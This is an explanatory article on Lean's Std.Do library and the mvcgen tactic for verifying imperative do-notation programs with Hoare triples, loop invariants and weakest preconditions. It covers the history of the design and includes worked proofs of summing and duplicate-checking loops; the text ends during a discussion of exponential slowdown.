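# Std.Do and mvcgen: verifying imperative programs in Lean

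## What Std.Do and mvcgen are for, and how they came about

Std.Do is a library for proving that imperative programs written in the language Lean meet their specifications. These programs can use loops, early exits and variables that change as the program runs. The library's main tool is mvcgen, which *Simpler do proofs with mvcgen* (Graf, 2026) calls a "monadic verification condition generator". Given a program and a claim about it, mvcgen works through the program and leaves smaller logical statements that together imply the claim. Sebastian Graf wrote both Std.Do and mvcgen in 2025 for the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

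Lean is an open-source proof assistant and programming language. One file can hold a function, a theorem about that function and a proof of the theorem. People mostly write the proof as a series of tactics, commands that each build a piece of it, and a small program called the kernel then checks the result. Even automation as elaborate as mvcgen needs no special trust, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof it builds. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. In July 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO (focused research organisation), a non-profit under Convergent Research. The FRO's funders include Alex Gerko and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to its *About* page.

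### Imperative programs in a functional language

A plain Lean function is a function in the mathematician's sense: it turns an input into an output and cannot overwrite a variable or throw an exception along the way. Programs that need such effects run in a monad, a type of computation with a fixed set of effects and a rule for running one step after another. Lean's `Id` monad has no effects at all. A state monad adds a value that the program can read and replace, an exception monad adds a way to fail, and `IO` covers files, the screen and the rest of the outside world. Do-notation is the syntax that lets a programmer write monadic code as if Lean were an ordinary imperative language:

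```lean
def total (xs : List Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut sum := 0
  for x in xs do
    sum := sum + x
  return sum
```

Here `let mut` declares a variable that may change, and `Id.run` turns the computation back into a plain number, so callers of `total` don't have to deal with a monad. Lean translates the loop into a call to a library function, `forIn`, which passes the current value of `sum` from each iteration to the next instead of modifying it in place. An early `return` makes the translation longer, because the loop must then pass along the returned value as well as its variables.

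Proving that `total xs` equals the sum of the list requires reasoning about that translation. The traditional way is to rewrite `forIn` as a fold (the standard function for accumulating a result over a list), generalise the claim from a starting value of 0 to any starting value, and argue by induction on the list. Lean FRO's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* shows that for a loop this simple, the traditional proof is about as short as one with mvcgen. But the traditional proof depends on the loop having no breaks or early returns, a body small enough to copy into the proof, and no effects beyond its one local variable. Larger programs tend to have none of these properties.

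### Triples, preconditions and invariants

Std.Do takes a different route, which goes back to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, with a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q. Sergey, in *Velvet*, a set of slides on another verifier for Lean, spells out the meaning: if S starts in any state that satisfies P, it does not crash, and if it terminates, the final state satisfies Q. One of Sergey's examples is

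{x < 18} y := 18 − x {y ≥ 0}

By contrast, {x < 18} x := y {y ≥ 0} is not a valid triple, because the precondition allows y to be negative.

The precondition in the valid example is stronger than necessary, since if x is 18, then y is 0 and the postcondition still holds. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive one that guarantees the postcondition, here x ≤ 18, and every other sufficient precondition implies it. For an assignment, we can find it by substitution. Replacing y with 18 − x in "y ≥ 0" gives 18 − x ≥ 0, which simplifies to x ≤ 18. For a sequence of statements, we work backwards. If the program continues with z := y − 3 and has to end with z ≥ 0, then y must be at least 3 before that last step, so x must be at most 15 at the start. Proving that a program always gives the right answer means showing that its weakest precondition is "true".

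Loops break this calculation, because nobody knows in advance how many steps to work back through. The remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every iteration preserves. For `total` a suitable invariant is "`sum` equals the sum of the elements visited so far". With that in hand, three things remain to prove:

- the sum of no elements is 0;
- if s is the sum of the visited elements and x comes next, then s + x is the sum of the visited elements including x;
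- once the loop has visited the whole list, s is the sum of the list.

These are verification conditions. They contain no loops or mutable variables, and Lean's general automation can prove them. The user has to find the invariant, which takes thought. The Lean FRO's *Overview* of the workflow explains that when a program calls another function, mvcgen uses a specification lemma, a Hoare triple already proved for that function, instead of analyzing the function's body again.

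### The first plan, and why Graf dropped it

The project became public at Lean Together 2025, a meeting of the Lean community. In a talk there on 14 January, de Moura listed "support for monadic code reasoning" among the features planned for the year. Loreaux (2025) opened a thread, *Lean FRO Meeting*, to discuss the talk, and a participant asked what the support would look like. Graf, who was one week into the work, replied on 15 January that he had in mind a tactic that takes a do-block and a postcondition and leaves three kinds of goal: loop invariants, purely logical statements that automation could hopefully prove, and statements about whatever effectful functions the program calls. The tactic was meant to support `break`, `continue`, early return and catching exceptions. He was using SatisfiesM, an existing experiment in the Lean library Batteries, to express "this do-block has this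 postcondition".

`SatisfiesM p x` attaches a postcondition p to a computation x. It holds if there is a second computation that returns each result with a proof that the result satisfies p, and that becomes x again when the proofs are removed. In `Id`, this means that p is true of the result. For a computation that may throw an exception, a lemma in Batteries shows that the definition is equivalent to p holding of a whenever x succeeds with a value a. A program that only throws an exception therefore satisfies every p, including "false". Similarly, for a program with mutable state, p applies only to the value the program returns, not to the state it leaves behind. In the documentation, the maintainers call `SatisfiesM` "not yet a satisfactory solution" for large monadic programs and advise against being overly ambitious with it.

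A month later Graf had given it up, for reasons that appear in the discussion under his request for feedback, *Monadic program logic* (Graf, 2025). On 15 February, Wojciech Nawrocki, one of several people at Carnegie Mellon University who had thought about the problem a couple of years earlier, described the obstacles they had met. Do-notation offered no way to state and prove a loop invariant. With SatisfiesM, one could prove properties of a successful result but nothing about the error when the program fails. This is a problem for a parser that should reject malformed input, because the rejection is the behaviour one wants to specify.

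Graf had reported a more basic difficulty the day before. He had been unable to prove, for SatisfiesM in general, the expected rule that if x satisfies p and x satisfies q, then x satisfies "p and q". This is probably because the definition supplies one computation whose results carry proofs of p and another whose results carry proofs of q, and an arbitrary monad has no operation for merging the two. The problem does not arise for exceptions alone, since the lemma in Batteries directly yields the conjunction. Graf then tried a weaker definition, got stuck on the logic's "for all", and abandoned the approach.

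Of the two complaints about SatisfiesM, Nawrocki's is easier to fix. Graf pointed out on 17 February that the program could catch the exception and return it as a value, which p could then describe. The lack of conjunction is a harder problem, because people routinely prove separate facts about a program and combine them later. Std.Do instead gives the postcondition a separate part for each kind of exception the program can throw, and users supply a loop invariant through the specification lemma for `forIn`.

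### The request for feedback

On 14 February 2025, Graf posted his request to anyone who wanted to verify code in do-notation. He sketched a Hoare triple whose precondition describes the starting state and whose postcondition describes the returned value and the final state. Users would be able to define the triple for their own monad and then use the rest of the logic and its automation. The prototype handled any combination of mutable state and exceptions on top of `Id` or `IO`, and used axioms to describe what the built-in `IO` functions do.

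Graf left out separation logic, the kind of Hoare logic that deals with pointers. When a program creates new memory cells as it runs, two references may point to the same cell, and separation logic is designed for reasoning about whether they do. This problem doesn't arise in programs with a fixed set of state variables, which were Graf's main interest. He had also experimented with a heap, but a heap that can hold values of any type sits one level above those values in Lean's hierarchy of types. Supporting it cluttered the logic even for programs without a heap, which he called "unacceptable."

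Graf cited F*, Dafny and Verus as examples of how the finished product should look. In these verification systems, programmers write specifications next to the code and an automatic solver does much of the proving. He wanted the same convenience in do-blocks, with Lean turning the annotations into ordinary theorems. Nawrocki doubted that this could always work. Some Lean programs contain proofs, for instance that an array index is in bounds, and such a proof may depend on the invariant of an earlier loop. The program does not type-check without the proof, so programmers cannot write it first and verify it afterwards. Graf answered that he meant functions that type-check on their own and are then given a contract, which excluded Nawrocki's example. He also thought the framework was unlikely to support `while true` loops.

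Most of the replies came from people with their own verification projects. Son Ho works on Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. He had built a tactic for Hoare-style proofs about code that may fail, and wanted something more general that could carry theorems over from one monad to another. Devon Tuma wanted to verify cryptographic code and hoped for a relational logic, one that compares two runs of a program. Graf postponed this until he knew more about the properties people wanted to express, since even the choice between comparing runs of one program and of two different programs affects the design. Mario Carneiro's main request was to keep the system extensible, so that the syntax for invariants could also be used for other logics, including the separation logic Iris, which a group was then porting to Lean. There was a longer argument about how Graf had decided to interpret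 monadic programs, particularly his move away from the established technique of Dijkstra monads.

### From prototype to release

Graf kept the prototype in his GitHub repository sgraf812/mpl. In March 2025, when Wrenna Robson was struggling to prove facts about an array after a loop, he offered it to her but warned that it was not ready for production. On 25 April he invited wider testing of a version tagged "pre-release". By then he considered the foundations settled, but he called the automation "hacky" and planned to write a proper generator of verification conditions next. He wrote it within about two months. On 27 June, having merged the work into Lean's own distribution, he archived the repository. From then on, anyone with a nightly build of Lean could try mvcgen.

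They had to do so almost without documentation. Alama (2025) had started the thread *proofs with Std.Do* for contributors to CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and in July the computer scientist Clark Barrett asked there where to find information about Std.Do. Graf replied on 21 July that the framework was in its "pre-release, use at your own risk" phase. The next day he moved the missing manual entry up his list, ahead of a known problem with formulas that grow exponentially.

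The framework first appeared in Lean 4.22.0, released on 14 August 2025. The release notes, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.22.0* (2025), list it under "Experimental: monadic verification framework" and credit it to two main changes, one adding the logic for statements about program state and the other adding Hoare triples and mvcgen. Graf posted a draft tutorial two days before the release and called the draft "complete enough" on release day. In January 2026, De Moura counted mvcgen among the achievements of 2025 in *The State of Lean* (2026), though Graf was still calling it experimental that month.

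By then, one of Nawrocki's complaints had been only partly addressed. Users of mvcgen could state a loop invariant, but only in the proof, away from the loop it described. The April prototype had included trial syntax for writing invariants in the program, and Graf put off a permanent version until the FRO had reworked do-notation as a whole. In 2026 do-notation gained clauses for preconditions, postconditions and invariants. *The Lean Language Reference* illustrates them with a loop much like `total`. The tactic that reads these clauses is vcgen, a faster reimplementation of mvcgen from the same year.

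## The logic of Std.Do and the dispute over its design

Every claim that mvcgen proves about a program is a Hoare triple, so the value of its proofs depends on what a triple means in Lean. *Predicate Transformers*, in the Lean Language Reference, defines a triple using ordinary functions, starting with predicates on the program's state.

### Assertions and postconditions

If the state is a single string, a predicate is a function that takes the string and returns a proposition, such as `fun s => s = "secret"`. `SPred` is the type of these predicates. It takes a list of types because a program may have several pieces of state. For example, an `SPred [Nat, Bool]` is a function of a number and a Boolean. Read-only settings count as state too. P entails Q, written P ⊢ₛ Q, if Q holds in every state where P holds. Corner brackets, as in ⌜2 < 3⌝, turn an ordinary proposition into a predicate.

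A precondition is a predicate of this kind. A postcondition, `PostCond`, has one part for a normal return, which can mention the returned value and the final state, and one part for each type of exception. Whether an exceptional part can mention the final state depends on how the monad stacks its effects. If the monad adds state on top of exceptions, throwing an exception discards the state. If it adds exceptions on top of state, the state survives and the postcondition can describe it. The type `PostShape` records the stacking with three constructors: one for no effects, one that adds a piece of state, and one that adds a type of exception.

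### From programs to preconditions

A predicate transformer, `PredTrans`, is a function from postconditions to preconditions. The type class `WP` assigns one to every program in a monad, and wp⟦x⟧ Q is the resulting weakest precondition of the program x for the postcondition Q. The triple ⦃P⦄ x ⦃Q⦄ then means

P ⊢ₛ wp⟦x⟧ Q

Std.Do accepts only conjunctive transformers, for which the precondition for "Q₁ and Q₂" is equivalent to the conjunction of the preconditions for Q₁ and Q₂. Graf wrote in his request for feedback that one user wanted to prove a global and a local specification of the same program separately and then combine them, and that building conjunctivity into `PredTrans` was "(sadly)" the only way he could make this work. Conjunctivity gives the rule for combining specifications that he had been unable to prove for SatisfiesM. If P₁ entails wp⟦x⟧ Q₁ and P₂ entails wp⟦x⟧ Q₂, then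 P₁ and P₂ together entail both weakest preconditions, and therefore the weakest precondition for "Q₁ and Q₂".

A second class, `WPMonad`, requires `wp` to respect the monad's two basic operations: `pure`, which returns a value without any effect, and bind (`>>=`), which runs one program and passes its result to the next. In the following table, N is the normal part of the postcondition, E is the exceptional part, and s is the starting state of a program in which state survives exceptions.

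| Program | Weakest precondition in state s |
|---|---|
| `pure a` | N a s |
| `get` | N s s |
| `set t` | N t |
| `throw e` | E e s |
| `x >>= f` | the weakest precondition of x, with N replaced by "the weakest precondition of `f a` for (N, E)", where a is the result of x |

The rules for `get`, `set` and `throw` follow from what happens when the program runs. *Std.Internal.Do.WP.Basic*, a module of Lean's library, defines the weakest precondition of a stateful program in state s as that of the computation obtained by supplying s. Running `get` from s returns s and leaves the state unchanged, so its weakest precondition is N s s. The bind rule leaves E unchanged because an exception in x ends the whole program.

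Here is a program that reads a counter, adds one and returns the old value:

```lean
def tick : StateM Nat Nat := do
  let n ← get
  set (n + 1)
  return n
```

We work backwards from `return n`, which requires N n s. The step before it, `set (n + 1)`, replaces the state with n + 1, so the requirement becomes N n (n + 1). The first step, `get`, sets n to the starting state s, so the weakest precondition of `tick` for any postcondition N is N s (s + 1). To prove that `tick` returns c and leaves the state at c + 1, we substitute that postcondition for N and get "s = c and s + 1 = c + 1". This simplifies to s = c, so `tick` satisfies the triple with that precondition.

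The specification needs the variable c, which doesn't appear in the program, because a postcondition has no direct access to the starting state. A postcondition also can't rely on facts from the precondition. Clément Blaudeau ran into this when he tried to specify an array lookup. He had `i < a.size` in the precondition, but Lean rejected `a[i]` in the postcondition because it had no proof that i was in bounds. Graf advised making such facts arguments of the theorem, since they don't depend on the state. Outside the triple, they stay available after the state has changed.

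Without a `WPMonad` instance, mvcgen is of little use. The Lean Language Reference demonstrates this with a list-reversing loop in a monad called `Identity`. This monad has a `WP` instance but lacks the `WPMonad` laws for `pure` and bind, so mvcgen leaves essentially the original goal. Each law has a one-word proof for `Identity`. Once both are proved, mvcgen and the automated tactic grind can finish the proof, given a suitable invariant.

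### A supply of fresh numbers

Graf's favourite example for exceptions is a function that hands out numbers until it reaches a limit. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```lean
structure Supply where
  limit : Nat
  counter : Nat
  inBounds : counter ≤ limit

-- Hands out the next number, or throws if none is left
def mkFresh : EStateM String Supply Nat := do
  let s ← get
  if h : s.counter = s.limit then
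    throw "no numbers left"
  else
    set { s with
      counter := s.counter + 1
      inBounds := by have := s.inBounds; omega }
    return s.counter

theorem mkFresh_spec (c : Nat) :
    ⦃fun s => ⌜s.counter = c⌝⦄
    mkFresh
    ⦃post⟨fun r s => ⌜r = c ∧ c < s.counter⌝,
          fun _ s => ⌜s.counter = c ∧ s.limit = c⌝⟩⦄ := by
  mvcgen [mkFresh] with grind
```

`EStateM` combines state with exceptions and keeps the state when a program throws. Suppose the counter is 4 and the limit is 5. The call returns 4 and leaves the counter at 5, so with c = 4 the normal part of the postcondition becomes "4 = 4 and 4 < 5". The counter is now at the limit, so the next call throws and leaves it at 5. For that call c = 5, and the exceptional part becomes "5 = 5 and 5 = 5".

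For the general proof, the rules in the table split the `if` into two cases. When the counter equals the limit, the exceptional part must hold for the unchanged state, and it does. Otherwise, the normal part must hold after the update, which reduces to c < c + 1. The theorem implies that consecutive calls never return the same number, since the counter always ends up above the number just returned.

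The specification is still weaker than the code because its postcondition does not include the original limit. A function that lowered the limit from 5 to 4 and then threw an exception would also satisfy the specification. Proving that the first call succeeds takes a second variable for the starting limit and a postcondition requiring that the limit stay the same.

Std.Do also has shorthand for postconditions with a standard exceptional part. Writing ⇓ makes that part false, so the program must not throw, and `mkFresh` then needs a precondition that some numbers are left. Writing ⇓? makes the exceptional part true, so nothing has to hold after an exception. A user called Théophile wanted ⇓? for cryptographic protocols, where a message may fail to parse or a signature may be invalid, and there is no useful description of when a function succeeds. The documentation calls the two versions total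 and partial correctness, but Graf explained that the distinction concerns exceptions, not programs that run forever.

### What the kernel checks

The kernel checks every proof that mvcgen builds, including its uses of specification lemmas, so a bug in the tactic should make a proof fail rather than let a false theorem through. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in vcgen, the successor to mvcgen. On a branch that the program could never reach, vcgen sometimes reported success while leaving a hole in the proof, and the kernel rejected the result. The kernel can also have bugs, and the reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several soundness fixes.

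The kernel can't check whether a `WP` instance describes its monad faithfully. The laws for `pure` and bind allow an instance in which `throw` satisfies every postcondition, so a program that always fails would meet any specification. An adequacy lemma provides the missing guarantee. For `Id`, it states that if running a program gives x and the weakest precondition for P holds, then P is true of x. Proofs about plain functions such as `total` also start with this lemma. In its tutorial, Lean FRO names the function's result, then uses the lemma to turn a claim about that result into one about the do-block. The library proves adequacy for its standard monads. When Markus de Medeiros, who works on the Lean port of the separation logic Iris, asked about new monads, Graf thought that each would probably need its own lemma.

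The kernel also does not check that compiled code behaves like the definitions it has verified. Lean 4.34.0 fixed such a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string.

Input and output need a different kind of assumption, because the functions that read files or print text do their work outside Lean's logic. Graf's prototype of February 2025 relied on axioms for them, which the kernel accepts without proof. More than a year later, *Std.Internal.Do.WP.Basic* covers `Id`, state, read-only state, optional results and exceptions, but has no instance for `IO`. Programmers can verify the parts of a program that do no input or output, but a theorem about the contents of a file still depends on axioms about files, and if those axioms contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement.

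### Dijkstra monads and the trouble with loops

Graf had started from a more general design based on Dijkstra monads. A Dijkstra monad pairs programs with specifications that also form a monad. It is named after Edsger Dijkstra, who introduced predicate transformers in the 1970s. *Dijkstra Monads for All*, a 2019 paper by Kenji Maillard and colleagues, obtains such pairings from an effect observation, a map from programs to specifications that sends `pure` to `pure` and `bind` to `bind`. Whoever sets up the logic can choose a specification monad that suits the properties they want to prove.

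Bas Spitters pointed Graf to this paper within hours of the request for feedback. Spitters works on SSProve, a framework for cryptographic proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, which already had a logic for comparing two probabilistic programs based on this approach. In November 2025, in the thread that Alama had started, Spitters cited applications to support the case: a verification of a version of the internet security protocol TLS designed to resist quantum computers, proofs connecting Rust code to low-level cryptographic routines, and a voting contract. This is good evidence that the general framework can support serious proofs. But it comes from specialists in one field, and Graf was building for Lean programmers who mostly want to verify a loop with some state and perhaps an exception.

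Until the week of his request, Graf's own prototype used effect observations. They worked well for most individual monads, but he found it "incredibly difficult" to prove a rule for `forIn` that holds in every monad. A loop invariant ought to be a predicate on the loop's variables, but an unknown specification monad has only specifications, not predicates. The invariant in his lemma was therefore a whole specification for each list of remaining elements, and Graf admitted that he had no real intuition for what it meant. The condition on the loop body was worse, because he could express the choice between continuing and breaking only as a disjunction between two inequalities, which would be hard to automate.

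With triples the same rule becomes readable. The invariant `inv` takes the elements still to visit and the current value b of the loop's variables. For each element x, with `rest` still to come, the user proves

```lean
⦃inv (x :: rest) b⦄
  f x b
⦃r => match r with
  | .yield b' => inv rest b'
  | .done b'  => inv [] b'⦄
```

Here `yield` means that the loop continues, and `done` means that it breaks. After a break, the invariant must hold as if no elements were left. The conclusion is that if `inv xs init` holds at the start, `inv [] b'` holds for the final value `b'`. For `total`, a suitable invariant is "b plus the sum of the remaining elements equals the sum of the list". Graf said he might have overlooked something about effect observations and asked to see a better version.

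The two designs are closer than the argument suggests. In Std.Do, `wp` also sends `pure` to `pure` and bind to bind, so it is itself an effect observation with `PredTrans` as the specification monad, though Graf had given up the freedom to choose a different one. This weakens his January 2026 argument that Dijkstra monads force a fixed interpretation of exceptions and therefore make `mkFresh` hard to specify. The objection is fair for a specification monad that settles in advance whether an exception counts as success or failure, but `PredTrans` leaves this open.

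De Medeiros had asked in July 2025 why `PostShape` allowed only state and exceptions. Graf answered that he wanted "a simple, closed definition", and asked for an effect that it couldn't model. De Medeiros couldn't think of one. But Devon Tuma had mentioned a candidate earlier in the same thread, when he explained that the meaning of a cryptographic program is a probability distribution over its results. Graf had replied that this use case should work nicely.

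### Probability, pointers and the bind rule

On 2 January 2026, Graf conceded the point in Alama's thread. He said he had first thought it was enough to fix the logic to state and exceptions. That was "great to get things starting" and covers most executable Lean programs, but it cannot handle probability distributions or separation logic. According to a listener in the thread *Sebastian Graf* (Degenne, 2026), Graf set the goal of working with 90% of program logics in his slides at Lean Together that month.

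Probability doesn't fit because a postcondition in Std.Do is either true or false of an outcome. For a program that flips a fair coin, one would rather assign each outcome a non-negative number and calculate the average:

wp(flip)(Q) = ½ Q(heads) + ½ Q(tails)

If Q is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the result is ½, the probability of heads. Let Q₁ be that assertion and Q₂ its opposite, 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Each has an average of ½. The counterpart of "and" for numbers is the smaller of the two, which is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the average of "Q₁ and Q₂" is 0. If the transformer were conjunctive, it would be ½, the smaller of the two averages. Conjunctivity, which lets users of Std.Do combine separate proofs, therefore fails for expected values, however `PostShape` is defined.

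Expected values do obey the bind rule as an equality. In separation logic the rule can fail. Specifications there mention only the memory that a program touches, and they carry an implicit promise to leave everything else as it was. Suppose x adds one to a cell that the specification doesn't mention, and f then subtracts one. The cell ends with its old value, so the program as a whole keeps the promise. But x breaks it, so a calculation that goes through the two steps separately fails. Reasoning from the steps to the whole remains valid, which leaves an inequality:

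wp(x)(a ↦ wp(f a)(Q)) ≤ wp(x >>= f)(Q)

For true-or-false assertions, ≤ means "entails". A tactic that computes the left-hand side still produces a sufficient precondition, so its proofs are sound. But the precondition may no longer be the weakest, so a correct program like the one above may fail verification.

### Assertions from any complete lattice

The solution came largely from Loom, another Lean framework for building verifiers. Spitters regarded Loom as an implementation of Dijkstra monads. Graf thought this used the term too loosely and preferred "ordered monad algebra", which he considered much easier to grasp. Such an algebra is a rule that turns a computation returning an assertion into a single assertion. For a coin flip, the rule takes the average, and for a stateful program, it evaluates the returned assertion in the final state. To find wp(x)(Q), one applies Q to the result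 of x and then uses the rule.

For this to work, the assertions must form a complete lattice, an order in which every collection has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Propositions ordered by implication qualify, with "for all" as the greatest lower bound and "there exists" as the least upper bound. So do predicates on a state and the non-negative numbers together with infinity. *Loom.WP.Basic* requires one complete lattice of assertions for normal results and another for exceptions.

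In November 2025 Graf announced that a Loom developer would spend the first quarter of 2026 generalising Std.Do so that Loom could build on it. The resulting change, #12965, appeared in June in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026), which describes it as a move from `SPred` to any `CompleteLattice`. The documentation of the new `WPMonad` class opens in almost the same words as Loom's. A state monad now adds a state argument to the underlying monad's assertions, and an exception monad adds an exceptional postcondition, so `mkFresh` keeps its two-part specification.

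*Std.Internal.Do.WP.Basic* derives the general lemmas for the new class from rules for `pure`, bind, monotonicity and weakening. The bind rule is the inequality above, so equalities that hold in the old Std.Do for operations built on bind are no longer provable in general. This has little effect on state and exceptions, because the equations that define their weakest preconditions are still exact. The module has no instances for probability distributions or a heap, so users with more unusual monads like these have to supply the instances themselves.

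One of Graf's old complaints about heaps was the clutter of `ULift`, which moves something up Lean's hierarchy of types. `SPred` still wraps every proposition in a `ULift`, but the complaint has become less pressing because the new instances use plain propositions and, since Lean 4.34.0, assertions can be at a different level of the hierarchy from the program's values.

The same release fixed vcgen's handling of framing, the step in separation logic that preserves facts about memory a function call doesn't touch. Previously, vcgen could get stuck on a leftover condition that none of its rules could prove. The Lean Language Reference also mentions programs that have a `WP` instance but no monad, such as programs in a language represented in Lean as syntax trees. Ten months earlier, Graf had hoped the approach would extend to such languages but had not yet seen an example.

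## Worked proofs and speed tests of the tactic

The weakest precondition of a three-line program like `tick` is easy to calculate by hand. mvcgen does the same calculation for longer programs, and most of its work is finding the right rule for the next piece of code.

### How mvcgen takes a program apart

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Verification Conditions*, mvcgen starts by simplifying the goal, which should then read P ⊢ₛ wp⟦e⟧ Q, the definition of a Hoare triple for the program e. The next step depends on what e is:

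- If e is an `if` or a `match`, mvcgen simplifies the condition. If that settles which branch runs, only that branch remains. Otherwise each branch becomes a separate goal.
- If e is a function call, mvcgen tries the specification lemmas for that function in order of priority. Lean comes with lemmas for `pure`, bind and `forIn`, so this step also handles sequences of statements and loops.
- If no lemma applies, mvcgen can replace the call with the function's body, provided that the user has marked the definition @[spec] or listed it in brackets, as in `mvcgen [mkFresh]`.

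The tactic then does the same with every new goal that still contains a program. The goals that don't are the verification conditions.

A lemma's precondition rarely matches exactly what is known at the call, so mvcgen has to show that what is known implies the precondition. Suppose a program calls `mkFresh` twice and `mkFresh_spec` is marked @[spec]. The lemma holds for every c, and its precondition is that the counter equals c. According to Lean's *Std.Tactic.Do.Syntax*, the tactic handles such cases by exposing the current state and reading the value from it. Here c becomes the current counter value, so the precondition holds trivially. For the second call, the tactic uses the lemma again with the new counter value, without unfolding `mkFresh`.

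When a function takes another function as an argument, the argument has no fixed code to prove a lemma about. The theorem can instead assume a Hoare triple for the argument. Lean FRO added support for such local specifications to mvcgen in version 4.29.0.

The lemma for `forIn` contains an unknown, the loop invariant. mvcgen leaves it as a goal called `inv1`, and the loop's verification conditions refer to `inv1` until the user supplies the invariant. Lean often fills in unknowns by matching a lemma against the goal, but mvcgen never does this for invariants. Finally, mvcgen names the remaining goals, tries a simple tactic on each and tidies up the notation. The user can prove what is left by hand or with `grind`.

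### Summing an array

Lean FRO's first example is nearly the same program as `total`, but for arrays:

```lean
def mySum (arr : Array Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut out := 0
  for n in arr do
    out := out + n
  return out

theorem mySum_correct_shorter (arr : Array Nat) : mySum arr = arr.sum := by
  generalize h : mySum arr = x
  apply Id.of_wp_run_eq h
  mvcgen invariants
  · ⇓⟨xs, out⟩ => ⌜xs.prefix.sum = out⌝
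  with grind
```

The first two lines of the proof name the result x and apply the adequacy lemma. What remains is to show that the weakest precondition of the do-block for "the result equals `arr.sum`" is true. The line with the bullet is the invariant. Here `out` is the current value of the mutable variable, and `xs` is a cursor, which splits the elements into a prefix that the loop has already read and a suffix still to come. On the array [3, 1, 4] they take these values:

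| `xs.prefix` | `xs.suffix` | `out` |
|---|---|---|
| [] | [3, 1, 4] | 0 |
| [3] | [1, 4] | 3 |
| [3, 1] | [4] | 4 |
| [3, 1, 4] | [] | 8 |

In every row, `out` is the sum of the prefix. To prove this for all arrays, mvcgen leaves the three verification conditions familiar from `total`:

| Name | Given | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| `vc1.step` | `pref.sum = b` | `(pref ++ [cur]).sum = b + cur` |
| `vc2.a.pre` | nothing | `[].sum = 0` |
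| `vc3.a.post.success` | `arr.toList.sum = r` | `r = arr.sum` |

The step condition is that if the invariant holds at one row of the first table, it holds at the next. With `pref` = [3], b = 3 and `cur` = 1, this means that the sum of [3, 1] is 4. The second condition is that the invariant holds at the top row, and the third is that the theorem follows from the invariant at the bottom row. The third takes some proof because the loop lemma is about the list of the array's elements, while the theorem is about the array's own `sum` function. The `grind` tactic proves all three.

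Lean FRO first gives a longer version of the proof, with a separate case for the invariant and for each condition. `mvcgen invariants ... with grind` is shorthand for that pattern. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026), the whole command now fails if `grind` can't prove every condition, and users who want to prove the remaining conditions themselves write `with try grind`.

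Users who don't remember the syntax for invariants can type `mvcgen invariants?` and get a suggestion. For a version of `mySum` on lists, Lean's documentation shows this one, where `l` is the list and `letMuts` stands for the loop's mutable variables:

```lean
⇓⟨xs, letMuts⟩ =>
  ⌜xs.prefix = [] ∧ letMuts = 0 ∨ xs.suffix = [] ∧ letMuts = l.sum⌝
```

The suggested invariant is that either the loop has read nothing and the total is 0, or it has read everything and the total is the sum of the list. mvcgen gets these two cases from the verification conditions for the start and end of the loop, so those conditions are easy to prove. But the step condition can't be proved, because the invariant is false partway through the loop. For example, after the loop has read the 3 in [3, 1, 4], neither the prefix nor the suffix is empty. The user still has to find a statement that covers the middle of the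 loop, which is the hard part of writing an invariant.

### Leaving a loop early

The second example checks whether a list is free of duplicates and stops as soon as it finds one:

```lean
def nodup (nums : List Int) : Bool := Id.run do
  -- The elements read so far
  let mut seen : Std.HashSet Int := ∅
  for n in nums do
    if n ∈ seen then
      return false
    seen := seen.insert n
  return true

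theorem nodup_correct (nums : List Int) : nodup nums ↔ nums.Nodup := by
  generalize h : nodup nums = r
  apply Id.of_wp_run_eq h
  mvcgen invariants
  · Invariant.withEarlyReturn
      (onReturn := fun result _ => ⌜result = false ∧ ¬nums.Nodup⌝)
      (onContinue := fun xs seen =>
        ⌜(∀ n, n ∈ seen ↔ n ∈ xs.prefix) ∧ xs.prefix.Nodup⌝)
  with grind
```

`List.Nodup` is Lean's definition of a list without duplicates. Because of the early return, the loop passes along a pair consisting of the set `seen` and an optional result that stays empty until the loop returns. The helper function `withEarlyReturn` hides this pair from the user and splits the invariant into `onReturn`, which describes the situation after an early return, and `onContinue`, which describes a loop that is still running. A third part, for exceptions, isn't needed in `Id`.

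On the list [5, 2, 5], `seen` grows from the empty set to {5} and then to {5, 2}. The third element is already in the set, so the function returns false. `onReturn` requires that the returned value is false and that the list contains a duplicate, and both conditions hold.

There are five verification conditions this time: one for the start, one for each branch of the `if`, and one for each way the loop can end. The two branches use different halves of the claim that `seen` and the prefix have the same elements. If the next element n is in `seen`, it is also in the prefix, so the list contains a duplicate. If n is not in `seen`, it is not in the prefix either, so the prefix still has no duplicates after n is added. The invariant "no duplicates so far" would be true at every step, but on its own it would be too weak to prove either branch. grind proves all five conditions, using facts about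 `List.Nodup` already available to it.

### The same theorems without mvcgen

Lean FRO's tutorial points out that the direct proof of `nodup_correct` is even shorter, but calls it "excessively golfed", meaning compressed at the expense of readability. The proof replaces the program's initial empty set with an arbitrary set `seen` and shows by induction on the list that the program returns true exactly when the list has no duplicates and none of its elements are in `seen`. Someone had to think of this stronger claim, just as someone had to think of the invariant, so the direct proof doesn't take much less thought even though it is shorter.

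It also depends on some lucky features of the program. The empty set occurs only once, so a single command can generalise it. If it occurred several times, the user would have to copy parts of the program into the proof. And grind can reason about this do-block only because the lemmas about running `pure` and bind in `Id` have a form it can search for. `Id.run_seq`, the corresponding lemma for another way of combining computations, lacks such a form. When grind fails for this reason, the user has to split the branches and simplify the monadic code by hand. Lean's tactics for splitting a proof along a function's branches don't reach branches inside a loop.

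Proofs with mvcgen never need to copy the program, and users can add support for new kinds of loops by proving a specification lemma for them. These are good reasons to expect mvcgen to do better on long programs, but the two examples can't confirm it. Both programs are only a few lines long, and the direct proof of each is about as short as the mvcgen proof or shorter.

### Why mvcgen could be slow

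Long programs also produce formulas that grow exponentially, a problem Graf acknowledged in July 2025. Suppose a program contains ten `if` statements in a row. By default, mvcgen analyses the code after each `if` separately for each branch, so it goes through the code after the second `if` four times and the code after the tenth 1,024 times, unless some conditions simplify away.

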